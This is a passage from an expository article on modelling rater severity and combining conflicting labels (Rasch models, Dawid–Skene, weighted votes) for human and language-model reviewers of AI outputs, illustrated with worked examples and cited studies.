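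The difficulty term allows for criteria on which high marks are rare. The threshold shows how hard it is to move up to a particular category. Suppose the categories are poor, fair and good, with thresholds of −1 for fair and 1 for good. For an output whose quality is one logit above the criterion's difficulty, two reviewers would give these ratings:

| Reviewer's severity | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
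| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

With only two categories there is one threshold, which merges into the other terms and leaves the equation for approvals.

Some versions estimate separate thresholds for each reviewer. A reviewer whose thresholds are far apart seldom uses categories outside the middle. This lets an analyst distinguish a reviewer who gives low marks from one who avoids extreme marks.

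A reviewer can also be severe on one criterion and lenient on another. In the interview study, B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation. The two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. B also flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than A within the same batches. Subtracting B's average severity from every score would therefore have overcorrected some criteria and moved the failure rate the wrong way. Zhang and Esposito note that the differences were largest for judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

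### Why reviewers must share outputs

If two reviewers have no outputs in common, the labels alone can't separate reviewer severity from output quality. Adding one logit to both a reviewer's severity and the quality of everything they labelled leaves every prediction the same. The reviewer may be harsh with good outputs or fair with mediocre ones. Telling these cases apart requires an assumption, such as that outputs were assigned to reviewers at random.

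Not every pair of reviewers has to share outputs. If A shares outputs with B, and B shares others with C, the model can compare A with C through B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that several ratings per output aren't enough if one group of raters works on outputs that nobody outside the group sees. For example, if one trio handled all the medical questions and another all the legal ones, the model couldn't compare the two trios' harshness, even with three reviewers on every answer.

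Comparing reviewers through long chains of intermediaries is also imprecise. With 100 shared answers, the interval for the gap between the lenient and harsh reviewers would extend about one logit either side of the estimate. If they were compared through an intermediary, with the same uncertainty in each link, the interval would extend about 1.5 logits. A common set of outputs that everyone labels gives direct comparisons but takes more of each reviewer's time. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on every batch, so that a change of staff never breaks the chain.

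### Telling erratic reviewers from harsh ones

Because the model gives a probability for every label, an analyst can measure how surprising a reviewer's labels are. The analyst squares the difference between the label (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and the predicted chance of approval *P*, then divides by *P*(1 − *P*). For an output with a 95% chance of approval, an approval scores 0.05 and a rejection scores 19. At the predicted rate of one rejection in 20 such outputs, the average score is 1. Two rejections in 20 would nearly double it, to 1.95.

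The plain average of these scores is called outfit. Infit is a weighted average that gives more influence to outputs near a reviewer's cut-off, so one bizarre label on an obvious output matters less. A consistently harsh reviewer should have infit and outfit values near 1, because the severity term already accounts for the rejections. Values well above 1 suggest erratic labelling, while values well below 1 mean the labels are too predictable, which could happen if reviewers copied one another or gave every criterion the same mark.

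Cong and colleagues flag raters whose infit or outfit falls outside the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. A flag is a reason to check the rater's labels, but it doesn't prove carelessness. For example, the only pharmacist on a panel might look erratic for rejecting fluent answers that contain dangerous doses when everyone else approves them.

Teams also need a rule for deciding when a rater is harsh or lenient enough to investigate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th. This keeps the number of investigations manageable, but it will flag about 5% of a large pool even if every rater is excellent. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, instead set a minimum size, which allows for the possibility that no rater is flagged. A rater counted as severe or lenient only if the estimate was more than 0.3 logits from the human standard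 and its 99% confidence interval excluded anything within 0.1 logits of that standard. A difference of 0.3 logits turns an 80% chance of approval into about 75%. The right minimum depends on how much error the product can tolerate.

### Severity that changes over time

The basic model gives each reviewer one severity for the whole project. The simplest way to check whether severity drifts is to estimate it separately for each week or batch. Zhang and Esposito did this for the gap between reviewers A and B in the nine batches that both scored. B was harsher in every batch, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would explain but showed no trend, so a constant correction was reasonable over months but less reliable for any single batch.

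If reviewers A and B had both become harsher at the same pace, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have seemed to get worse. To detect shared drift, a team needs a fixed reference, such as outputs with adjudicated answers that it puts back in the queue at intervals. Reviewers may remember these outputs, so the team should have enough to rotate.

Mignemi and colleagues model two more specific changes. One term allows a rating to depend on the quality of the previous case, since a mediocre answer may look worse after an excellent one. A smooth curve allows a rater's ability to tell good cases from bad to change over the session, as it might with practice or fatigue. Both require a record of the order in which each person saw the outputs, which is easy to save but impossible to reconstruct later. They also require a lot of data. The researchers demonstrated the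 model on a smell test with many raters and a recorded order, and few labelling projects will have comparable data.

### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to a well-known set of human ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. The set contains 6,312 ratings by 15 trained people, covering 639 articles and 19 sources of summaries. Most of the sources were language models, but they also included human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

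Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more people. Quadratic weighted kappa on those was modest:

| Quality | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.48 | 0.39–0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38–0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21–0.40 |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, with most raters giving many 7s. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

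The Rasch estimates were more useful for identifying individual raters than the kappa of 0.47, which describes only the group as a whole. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale. Using these results, a manager could go through some of rater 10's scores with them.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of the models. By average score, T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, ranked first. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries from the same collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles ranked second, and one of the same size trained with human feedback ranked third. A simpler statistical model with no terms for raters moved the human-feedback model up to second. In the full Rasch model, the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model and a smaller one trained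 the same way ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models, some of which looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them. They note that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored the human-feedback model that rose to the top.

### Can the adjusted scores be compared?

The new ranking is less secure than the findings about raters, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each source of summaries. Adding one logit to every quality and every severity doesn't change the model's predictions, so each fit needs a rule for where to put zero. If the rule sets average severity to zero, each source's quality is measured relative to its own raters. A source that happened to get harsher raters would then score lower because of them, which is the error the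 adjustment should remove. If the rule sets average quality to zero, every source has the same average quality.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) faced the same problem in *Rating the Raters* when they compared a scale built from human ratings with one built from language models' ratings. They note that positions on the two scales aren't directly comparable, although distances within each scale are. One solution is to shift one scale until a shared item has the same position on both. They also fixed the quality estimates from one fit and carried them over to the next, so that only the raters' severities and thresholds could change.

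Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include all 19 sources in one model, with a term for each source, but could not estimate the model. A likely reason is that every summary comes from a single source, so the model can't separate the effect of a source from the quality of its summaries. An analyst could avoid this problem by leaving out the source terms, estimating the quality of each summary in one joint model, and then averaging the results for each source.

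A joint model would also use more overlap between raters. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 per source, and linking 15 raters takes at least 14 pairings. Some of the separate fits may therefore depend on a few shared summaries or on assumptions about how quality varies.

The design of the original study raises a further doubt about the explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so a rater who is equally harsh on all 19 lowers their averages by a similar amount, which can't change their order much. The ranking must have changed partly for other reasons, such as raters being harsher on some models than on others, noise in the estimates, or the lack of a common zero. The ranking had already begun to change in the simpler statistical model, which ignored raters. Comparing the scores that one rater gave to summaries of the same article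 would be a good test, because the rater's overall severity cancels out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept, which seems the right description of the new ranking.

### Adjusted labels as a reference

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used adjusted human ratings as the reference labels for testing scorers. Veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from AI answers on how much harm each could do if it were wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). Three people rated each claim. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.467, which is too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

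A Rasch model with separate thresholds for each annotator suggested that the annotators differed mainly in how they used the scale. Their overall sensitivity to harm was similar, apart from one practitioner. For all but one annotator, the thresholds were in the right order, with each higher score requiring more potential harm. Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the differences were systematic and not due to inconsistent scoring. They then calculated the score each claim would get from a rater with average thresholds. The best automated scorer's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with these scores.

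This adjustment is a reasonable way to combine ratings from people with different habits, and it keeps information that a majority vote would lose. However, average thresholds are only a convention. If the outlying practitioner understood the risks best, the adjustment would correct for that knowledge as if it were a personal habit.

### Automated scorers as raters

The same methods work on language-model scorers, which can also be harsh or lenient in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but on items where the scorers almost all agreed, leniency rates ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for another. More detailed prompts reduced leniency, from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with a long one.

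Sunkavalli had 12 language models each score the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times, then measured each model's severity against existing human scores. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. In a separate set of English essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by 1% or less.

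These differences matter when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under one harsh model's scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate that model's average offset and subtracted it. Wrong failures fell to 10% of essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. Most of the possible gain in accuracy came from the first few essays. The typical error across the models fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, and to 160 with 100. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no constant correction can fix.

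Automated scorers' severity also changed when providers updated their models. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, the largest by 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Zhang and Esposito sensibly advise treating each version as a different rater, since a scorer can change overnight, while a human reviewer may drift over months.

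Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale that thousands of people had set by rating how hateful social media comments were. In this study, a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily than most people, and a content filter based on them would reject more comments. Comparing severity across studies therefore requires checking which end of each scale counts as harsh.

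The models' severity also depended on the order of the survey questions and on which question was being answered. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly less likely to call comments hateful. A model could be more likely than expected to apply the general label of hate speech but less likely to say that a comment called for violence. The models' agreement was high on the question about violence (alpha 0.76), but the thresholds for its five answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

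### Limits of severity models

Finding a severe scorer doesn't necessarily change which scorer a team should choose. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change how the models ranked by agreement with human scores. The correction produced 16 pairwise changes in the ranking, but chance could explain even the largest. The test could have missed modest effects.

The Rasch model also fitted those data poorly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, below the expected value of 1, because each scoring model's marks on the five criteria for an essay tended to rise and fall together. Sunkavalli therefore treated the Rasch estimates as descriptive and confirmed the order of severity with simple averages, which was possible because every model had scored every essay. This check is often unavailable with human reviewers, whose assignments only partly overlap.

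Reviewers' severity may explain only part of their disagreement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) had people rate how thoroughly AI developers report on their systems' effects, and modelled variation among both annotators and items. In five of seven categories, the items varied more than the annotators. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators, though both estimates were uncertain. Training the harshest annotators would have done little to reduce disagreement in that category, and defining it more clearly might have helped more.

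Shared errors are harder to detect because these models assume that raters' errors are independent once quality and severity are known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models with human labels and found that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Together, the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent scorers. A Rasch model fitted to their scores would treat a unanimous mistake as strong evidence about the item's quality, and all nine would look reliable.

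The choice of raters can also change the quality estimates considerably. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to human and automated ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 when all eight people and all 17 language models were included, and 0.69 when only the three human experts and the seven largest language models were. Adjusting for severity had not made the eight people interchangeable with the three experts, because reviewers' judgements can differ in more than severity.

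## How should conflicting votes be weighted?

The lenient and harsh reviewers in the running example disagree on 284 of the 1,000 answers. A developer who wants one reference label per answer has to resolve these disagreements, and a majority vote can't break a tie between two people. If the developer knows both reviewers' error rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance that each disputed answer is acceptable.

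### What a split vote implies

The calculation starts with the odds that an answer is acceptable before anyone has labelled it, which are four to one if 80% of answers are acceptable. Each vote then multiplies the odds by how often the reviewer casts that vote on acceptable answers divided by how often they cast it on unacceptable ones. The table includes the moderate reviewer, who approves 90% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones.

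| Reviewer | An approval multiplies the odds by | A rejection divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50) | 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05) |
| Moderate | 4.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.20) | 8 (0.80 ÷ 0.10) |
| Harsh | 8 (0.80 ÷ 0.10) | 4.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.20) |

The lenient reviewer approves half of all bad answers but rejects only 5% of good ones, so their rejection is strong evidence and their approval is weak evidence. For the harsh reviewer, approval is the stronger evidence.

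If only the lenient reviewer approves an answer, the odds that it is acceptable are 4 × 1.9 ÷ 4.5, or 1.69 to one, a probability of 0.63. If only the harsh reviewer approves it, the odds are 4 ÷ 10 × 8, or 3.2 to one, a probability of 0.76. Both kinds of disputed answer are therefore more likely to be acceptable than not. Approving all 284 disputed answers would produce 100 errors, compared with 184 for rejecting them all.

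### One weight per reviewer

Many voting schemes give each reviewer a single weight. An approval adds the weight to a total, a rejection subtracts it, and the answer passes if the total is positive. With two reviewers, the one with the larger weight wins every dispute, so the scheme approves answers that only that reviewer likes and rejects answers that only the other likes, although Bayes' rule would approve both groups.

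Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, reject weighted voting because a biased reviewer who is often wrong may still provide as much information as a more accurate one, if the analyst allows for the direction of the bias. A reviewer who approves 90% of outputs regardless of quality provides no information, because their votes don't change the odds that an output is good.

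This objection is slightly too strong for approve-or-reject labels. Weights of 1.47 for the lenient reviewer and 1.79 for the harsh one reproduce Bayes' rule exactly if the developer also adds 0.84 to every total. But that constant depends on which reviewers voted, so a team whose reviewers label different outputs still needs two numbers for each person.

Knowing the reviewers' error rates doesn't always change the labels. On a panel of the lenient, moderate and harsh reviewers, Bayes' rule and majority vote give the same verdict for every combination of votes, and both are right on 94.4% of answers. Bayes' rule adds only an estimate of how likely each verdict is to be right. An answer that passes two to one has a 94% chance of being acceptable if the lenient reviewer dissented, and an 88% chance if the moderate or harsh reviewer did.

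Majority vote and Bayes' rule give different verdicts if two lenient reviewers work with a careful one, who is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers. The lenient pair outvotes the careful reviewer to accept 84 answers, only 43% of which are acceptable. Bayes' rule rejects those 84 and is right on 95.1% of all answers, compared with 93.9% for majority vote. The team would do better to use the careful reviewer's labels alone than to take a majority vote.

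Passonneau and Carpenter give a more dramatic example, in which two annotators choose a category with a prevalence of 20% and a third chooses the other category. The probability that the majority is right is only 0.11. This is partly because of the low prevalence, but even at 50% prevalence the probability would be 0.34, so the majority would still probably be wrong.

### Weights based on agreement

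A team that doesn't know its reviewers' error rates might weight each reviewer by their average kappa with the others. For the lenient, moderate and harsh reviewers, these averages are 0.29, 0.35 and 0.32. Any two outweigh the third, so the result is the same as a majority vote. On the panel with two lenient reviewers, the careful reviewer is the best of the three and has the highest average kappa, at 0.42 against 0.35 for each of the others. The careful reviewer still loses whenever both lenient reviewers vote the other way. With only two reviewers, both have the same kappa, so their votes get equal weight.

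Another approach is to give more weight to annotators who agree with the consensus. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) evaluates such a rule from a system that sorts shop receipts for inflation statistics. Annotators vote on whether a product name belongs in a category, such as granulated sugar, or should be rejected. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 each time they agree with the weighted consensus, and falls by 0.1 each time they don't, within limits of 0 and 2.

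The upper limit largely prevents the weights from separating accurate annotators from mediocre ones. Someone who agrees with the consensus 90% of the time gains 0.08 in weight per vote on average and reaches the limit after about 12 votes, while someone who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 per vote and reaches it after about 50. In Beskorovainyi's simulations, the median final weight was 2.0 for both experts (85% to 97% accurate) and mediocre annotators (58% to 72% accurate).

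The rule carries a further risk when an automated model also votes. In the receipt system, a model trained on the labels becomes an extra voter once it passes a quality check, and its weight starts and updates as a person's does. Beskorovainyi warns that the model could reinforce its own errors. For example, a model that had learned the lenient reviewer's habits would in effect give that reviewer a second vote, and both their weights would rise whenever they outvoted a colleague. Possible safeguards are a lower limit on the model's weight and a fixed share of items that only humans label. The study tested neither, and its simulations had no model among the voters, so the size of the risk is unknown.

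### Estimating error rates from the votes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, but their method is now a standard way to combine labels. For approvals and rejections, it has these parts:

- Every output is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the prevalence is unknown.
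- Each reviewer has a sensitivity and a false-approval rate, which are the same for every output.
- Reviewers' errors are conditionally independent.

A Rasch model, by contrast, usually gives each reviewer a single severity.

The team knows neither which outputs are acceptable nor how often each reviewer is wrong, but it can estimate both with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM). The algorithm can start from a guess about which outputs are acceptable and count each reviewer's errors against that guess. It then uses the resulting error rates and Bayes' rule to re-estimate which outputs are acceptable, and repeats both steps.

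Suppose the lenient, moderate and harsh reviewers all label the 1,000 answers. A convenient first guess is that the majority is always right. The majority approves 804 answers and rejects 196. The lenient reviewer approves 773 of the 804, a sensitivity of 96%, and 87 of the 196, a false-approval rate of 44%. Starting rates for the other two reviewers are calculated the same way.

One round then has two steps. In the expectation step, the algorithm applies Bayes' rule to each combination of votes, using the starting rates. The 87 answers that only the lenient reviewer approved get a 15% chance of being acceptable. In the maximisation step, the algorithm counts again, treating each of those 87 as 0.15 of an acceptable answer and 0.85 of an unacceptable one. These fractional counts give new estimates:

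| | Starting estimate | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Lenient: sensitivity | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Lenient: false-approval rate | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Moderate: sensitivity | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate: false-approval rate | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Harsh: sensitivity | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Harsh: false-approval rate | 6% | 8% | 10% |

The starting estimates overstate the accuracy of all three reviewers, because each person's own vote helps decide what counts as right. Further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values, in a process Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", and the algorithm stops when the estimates no longer change.

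Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied the method to three radiologists who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for a thickened lung lining. If we treat the majority vote as correct, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The fitted model's estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%. Even with so many X-rays, the standard errors of these estimates were 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition. A team labelling a good chatbot's answers would have few bad answers to work with, so its estimates of how often each reviewer approves a bad answer would also be imprecise.

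### Why two reviewers are too few

With *R* reviewers, there are 2*R* + 1 numbers to estimate, two error rates for each reviewer and the prevalence. Their votes on an output can form 2^*R* combinations. The counts of these combinations must add up to the total number of outputs, so only 2^*R* − 1 of them are free to vary, and the data can't determine more unknowns than that.

| Reviewers | Numbers to estimate | Independent counts |
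|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

In the running example, two reviewers' votes are not enough to settle their disagreements. Both reviewers approve 618 answers and both reject 98. The lenient reviewer alone approves 242, and the harsh reviewer alone approves 42. The same counts would arise if only 70% of answers were acceptable, the lenient reviewer had a sensitivity of 98% and a false-approval rate of 58%, and the harsh reviewer had rates of 84% and 24%. The chance that an answer is acceptable would then be 0.45 instead of 0.63 when only the lenient reviewer approves it, and 0.28 instead of 0.76 when only the harsh reviewer does. Based on these chances, the team would approve all 284 disputed answers under the original assumptions but reject them all under the alternative ones. More votes from the same two people would not show which assumptions are right.

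Walter and Irwig list extra assumptions that make two reviewers enough. The team might already know one reviewer's error rates from adjudicated outputs, or the two reviewers might label outputs from two chatbots that differ in quality. If each reviewer's error rates are the same for both chatbots, there are six independent counts from which to estimate six unknown numbers.

Three reviewers can be enough to weight the votes, but only if all of them do better than chance. Without that assumption, the votes fit equally well with the opposite interpretation, in which the outputs that seem good are bad and the reviewers are usually wrong. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule this out by requiring every reviewer to approve good outputs more often than bad ones. That is reasonable for most teams, but it would misrepresent a reviewer who had misread the instructions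 and reversed the labels.

Labels from three reviewers also provide no spare counts for testing the model's assumptions, while labels from four provide six. A team that wants to check for shared errors should therefore have at least four people label some of the same outputs.

### Shared errors

Dawid–Skene treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so its estimates can be badly wrong when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident tone misleads the two lenient reviewers on the careful reviewer's panel into identical errors. Because the two never disagree, the model fits best if they are never wrong. It would estimate that the careful reviewer rejects 15% of good answers and approves 31% of bad ones, when both rates are really 5%, and would adopt the lenient pair's verdict on every answer with complete confidence.

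Real errors rarely overlap so completely, but Walter and Irwig expect some overlap among clinicians with similar training. They note that the method then underestimates error rates and may make a reviewer look less skilled only because the others share mistakes. In their own results, the radiologist with the highest estimated error rates may really have been less accurate, or the other two may have made correlated errors.

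### Outputs of varying difficulty

Errors can also overlap without any shared bias, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 2% of easy outputs and 38% of hard ones, and half the outputs are hard. Each reviewer has an overall error rate of 20%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 4% of outputs, but because both make most of their errors on the hard outputs, they are both wrong on about 7.2%.

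Han and colleagues extend Dawid–Skene to allow for this. In their simplest version,

log-odds of a correct label = reviewer's ability − output's difficulty

The model includes one ability estimate per reviewer for acceptable outputs and another for unacceptable ones, so it still distinguishes harsh reviewers from lenient ones. More complex versions add terms for guessing and for how sharply an output separates good reviewers from poor ones.

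The researchers fitted 18 models to ratings of roughly 4,000 dental X-rays, each checked for early decay by the same five dentists. They used each fitted model to simulate new ratings and compared these with the real ones. Dawid–Skene reproduced how often each dentist saw decay, but it predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists disagreed. The simplest model with a term for X-ray difficulty matched the real ratings on both measures.

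The results were less clear on a second dataset, in which nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another. No model reproduced the spread of votes, and Dawid–Skene predicted held-out ratings slightly better than a version of it that included difficulty. Most of these workers had labelled only a small part of the data. Neither test compared the models' labels with correct answers, so a better fit to the votes does not necessarily mean more accurate labels.

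### Confident labels despite low agreement

Passonneau and Carpenter argued that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor labels. For each of 45 words, trained college students had marked which dictionary sense applied in about 1,000 sentences. Their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from untrained online workers and combined them using Dawid–Skene. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the resulting labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. The verb "ask" had an alpha of only 0.20, but 83% of its labels exceeded that probability. The online labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

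The Dawid–Skene model has the advantage of giving a probability for each label, which agreement statistics don't. But the comparison doesn't show that the labels were right. The alphas and the probabilities came from different people, and 25 votes can produce a very confident result even if each one is unreliable. That confidence also depends on the errors being independent. The students' labels matched the online workers' most popular choice more often than they matched the Dawid–Skene label, so they don't support preferring the model to a simple vote.

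The method also assumes that each sentence has one true sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on this for the same kind of label. Three professional lexicographers independently chose senses for 363 items, and all three agreed on only 35.5%. Agreement rose considerably when similar senses were merged. A probability of 0.99 may therefore mean only that most people would choose that sense. The same would be true when a minority of reviewers has a reasonable objection to an output.

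### Gains over majority vote

Beskorovainyi compared the voting methods on 1,500 simulated items, half of them valid, with 12 simulated annotators. Five were experts, five were mediocre, and two were wrong at least half the time. These are the shares of labels that each method recovered correctly with five votes per item:

| Annotators | Majority vote | Consensus weights | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
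| Original mix | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| No one worse than chance | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Original mix, but too ready to reject | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |

Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote was largest when annotators were too harsh, because it estimates separate error rates for valid and invalid items. With three to seven votes per item, it led by 9 to 11 percentage points in that case, compared with 6 to 7 for the original mix and 3 to 3.5 when no annotator was worse than chance. Running the consensus rule over the items 20 times hardly changed its results, so its weakness isn't due to making only a single pass.

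The strongest classifier tested also improved with better labels. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.970 when trained on majority votes, 0.988 with Dawid–Skene labels and 0.997 with correct labels. For a simpler classifier, the choice of method changed the score by less than 0.01.

These gains are probably close to a best case, because few reviewers of AI outputs will meet all the conditions of the simulation. The simulated annotators made independent errors on equally difficult items, as Dawid–Skene assumes, and each labelled about 625 items.

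Real labels give some support for weighting votes with Dawid–Skene. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), online workers marked sentences that gave advice in two Reddit forums. The researchers also labelled 313 of the sentences themselves, and Dawid–Skene matched their labels better than majority vote did. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.57, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

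A developer can also train on the probabilities instead of choosing a single label. An answer with a 63% chance of being acceptable counts as 0.63 of an approval and 0.37 of a rejection. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, this recovered the true relationship much better than training on the likelier label. Even choosing labels at random according to their probabilities worked better than using the likelier label. However, the simulation used the correct probabilities. If reviewers share errors, the estimated probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1, and much of the benefit may disappear.

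### Reliability in preference training

Reviewers who compare two responses can't be harsh or lenient in the same way, because marking both down leaves their order unchanged. They can still be careless or consistently wrong. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each worker's reliability together with a reward, or quality score, for each item:

log-odds of preferring A to B = worker's reliability × (A's reward − B's reward)

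A worker with a reliability of 1 is ideal, one with 0 chooses at random, and one with −1 tends to prefer the worse item. If every worker's reliability is 1, the model becomes the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats everyone's choices alike.

On real data, the gains were small. In 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for Bradley–Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers, which left less to correct. On 11,763 comparisons of how difficult passages were to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, but an older reliability model reached 70.0%.

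The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who chose at random, always favoured one side or deliberately gave wrong answers. Methods that estimated reliability held up much better than Bradley–Terry as these workers rose to 44% of the total. With few comparisons and no malicious workers, estimating reliability could slightly reduce accuracy, because the method had to estimate more numbers from the same data. None of these tests involved AI outputs.

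In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to preferences between AI responses, using three labels (first response better, second better, or tied). They dropped the pairs that Dawid–Skene classed as ties and trained language models directly on the rest, without a separate reward model. Pairs on which reliable annotators agreed had more influence. Under the main weighting formula, a unanimous pair had a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair still had 0.50, more than half as much.

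The researchers compared their method with ordinary vote-counting across two language models, two datasets and three training methods, for 12 comparisons in total. Their method raised the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts for response length, in all 12, by between 0.1 and 11.7 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, it raised the score in ten comparisons and slightly lowered it in two. One of the largest gains came where training on ordinary votes had cut a model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. The new method raised it to 26.1%, still well below its starting point.

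Tests on one model and one dataset suggest where the improvement came from:

| Training data | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | 43.7% |
| Ordinary votes, without the pairs annotators were least sure of | 45.2% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, all pairs weighted equally | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, weighted by agreement | 46.6% |

Dropping the pairs that annotators were unsure about achieved about half of the full gain. Dawid–Skene also removed many doubtful pairs, since it classed 29% of this dataset as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Some of its benefit may therefore come from discarding such pairs rather than from estimating which annotators are reliable.

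The reliability estimates had weaknesses. In one dataset, some annotators got very low scores mainly because they had labelled few pairs. The other dataset didn't identify its annotators, so Huang, Zong and colleagues treated all labels in the same position in the list as one person's. A team that wants to weight its reviewers' votes should record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person to estimate their error rates.

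## When is disagreement more than error?

Dawid–Skene's assumption that every output has one correct label doesn't fit every disagreement. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a speech for Maria, a colleague who is retiring after 20 years. The speech thanks Maria for 30 years of service, lasts four minutes, and jokes that she still prints out every email. Reviewers could disagree about it in three ways:

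- One reviewer approves the speech without noticing the wrong number of years. That is a mistake, and the reviewer would correct it after rereading the request.
- The rubric requires speeches to be "brief". One reviewer thinks four minutes is brief and another expected one minute. The criterion is ambiguous, and a limit in minutes would settle the matter.
- The rubric forbids jokes that demean people. Two reviewers understand the rule and have noticed the same joke, but one considers it affectionate and the other considers it an insult to older workers. They differ in values, and would probably still disagree after a long discussion.

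Banning all jokes about age would make the last two reviewers' labels match, but only by adopting one reviewer's view. It can also be hard to tell whether reviewers have different values or are interpreting a poorly defined word differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to infer what the writer meant, from vague ones, which rely on a loosely defined concept such as "stereotype". "Demeaning" is vague in this sense, so the team should define it before concluding that its reviewers have different values.

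### Reviewers who find both labels reasonable

A single reviewer may also think that approving and rejecting an output are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one label is reasonable. If a form offers only "approve" and "reject", the reviewer has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

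In Guerdan and colleagues' model, a reviewer first forms a response set, which contains every label they consider reasonable, and then picks one label from it. Very different response sets can produce the same votes. Suppose 100 reviewers label two outputs:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
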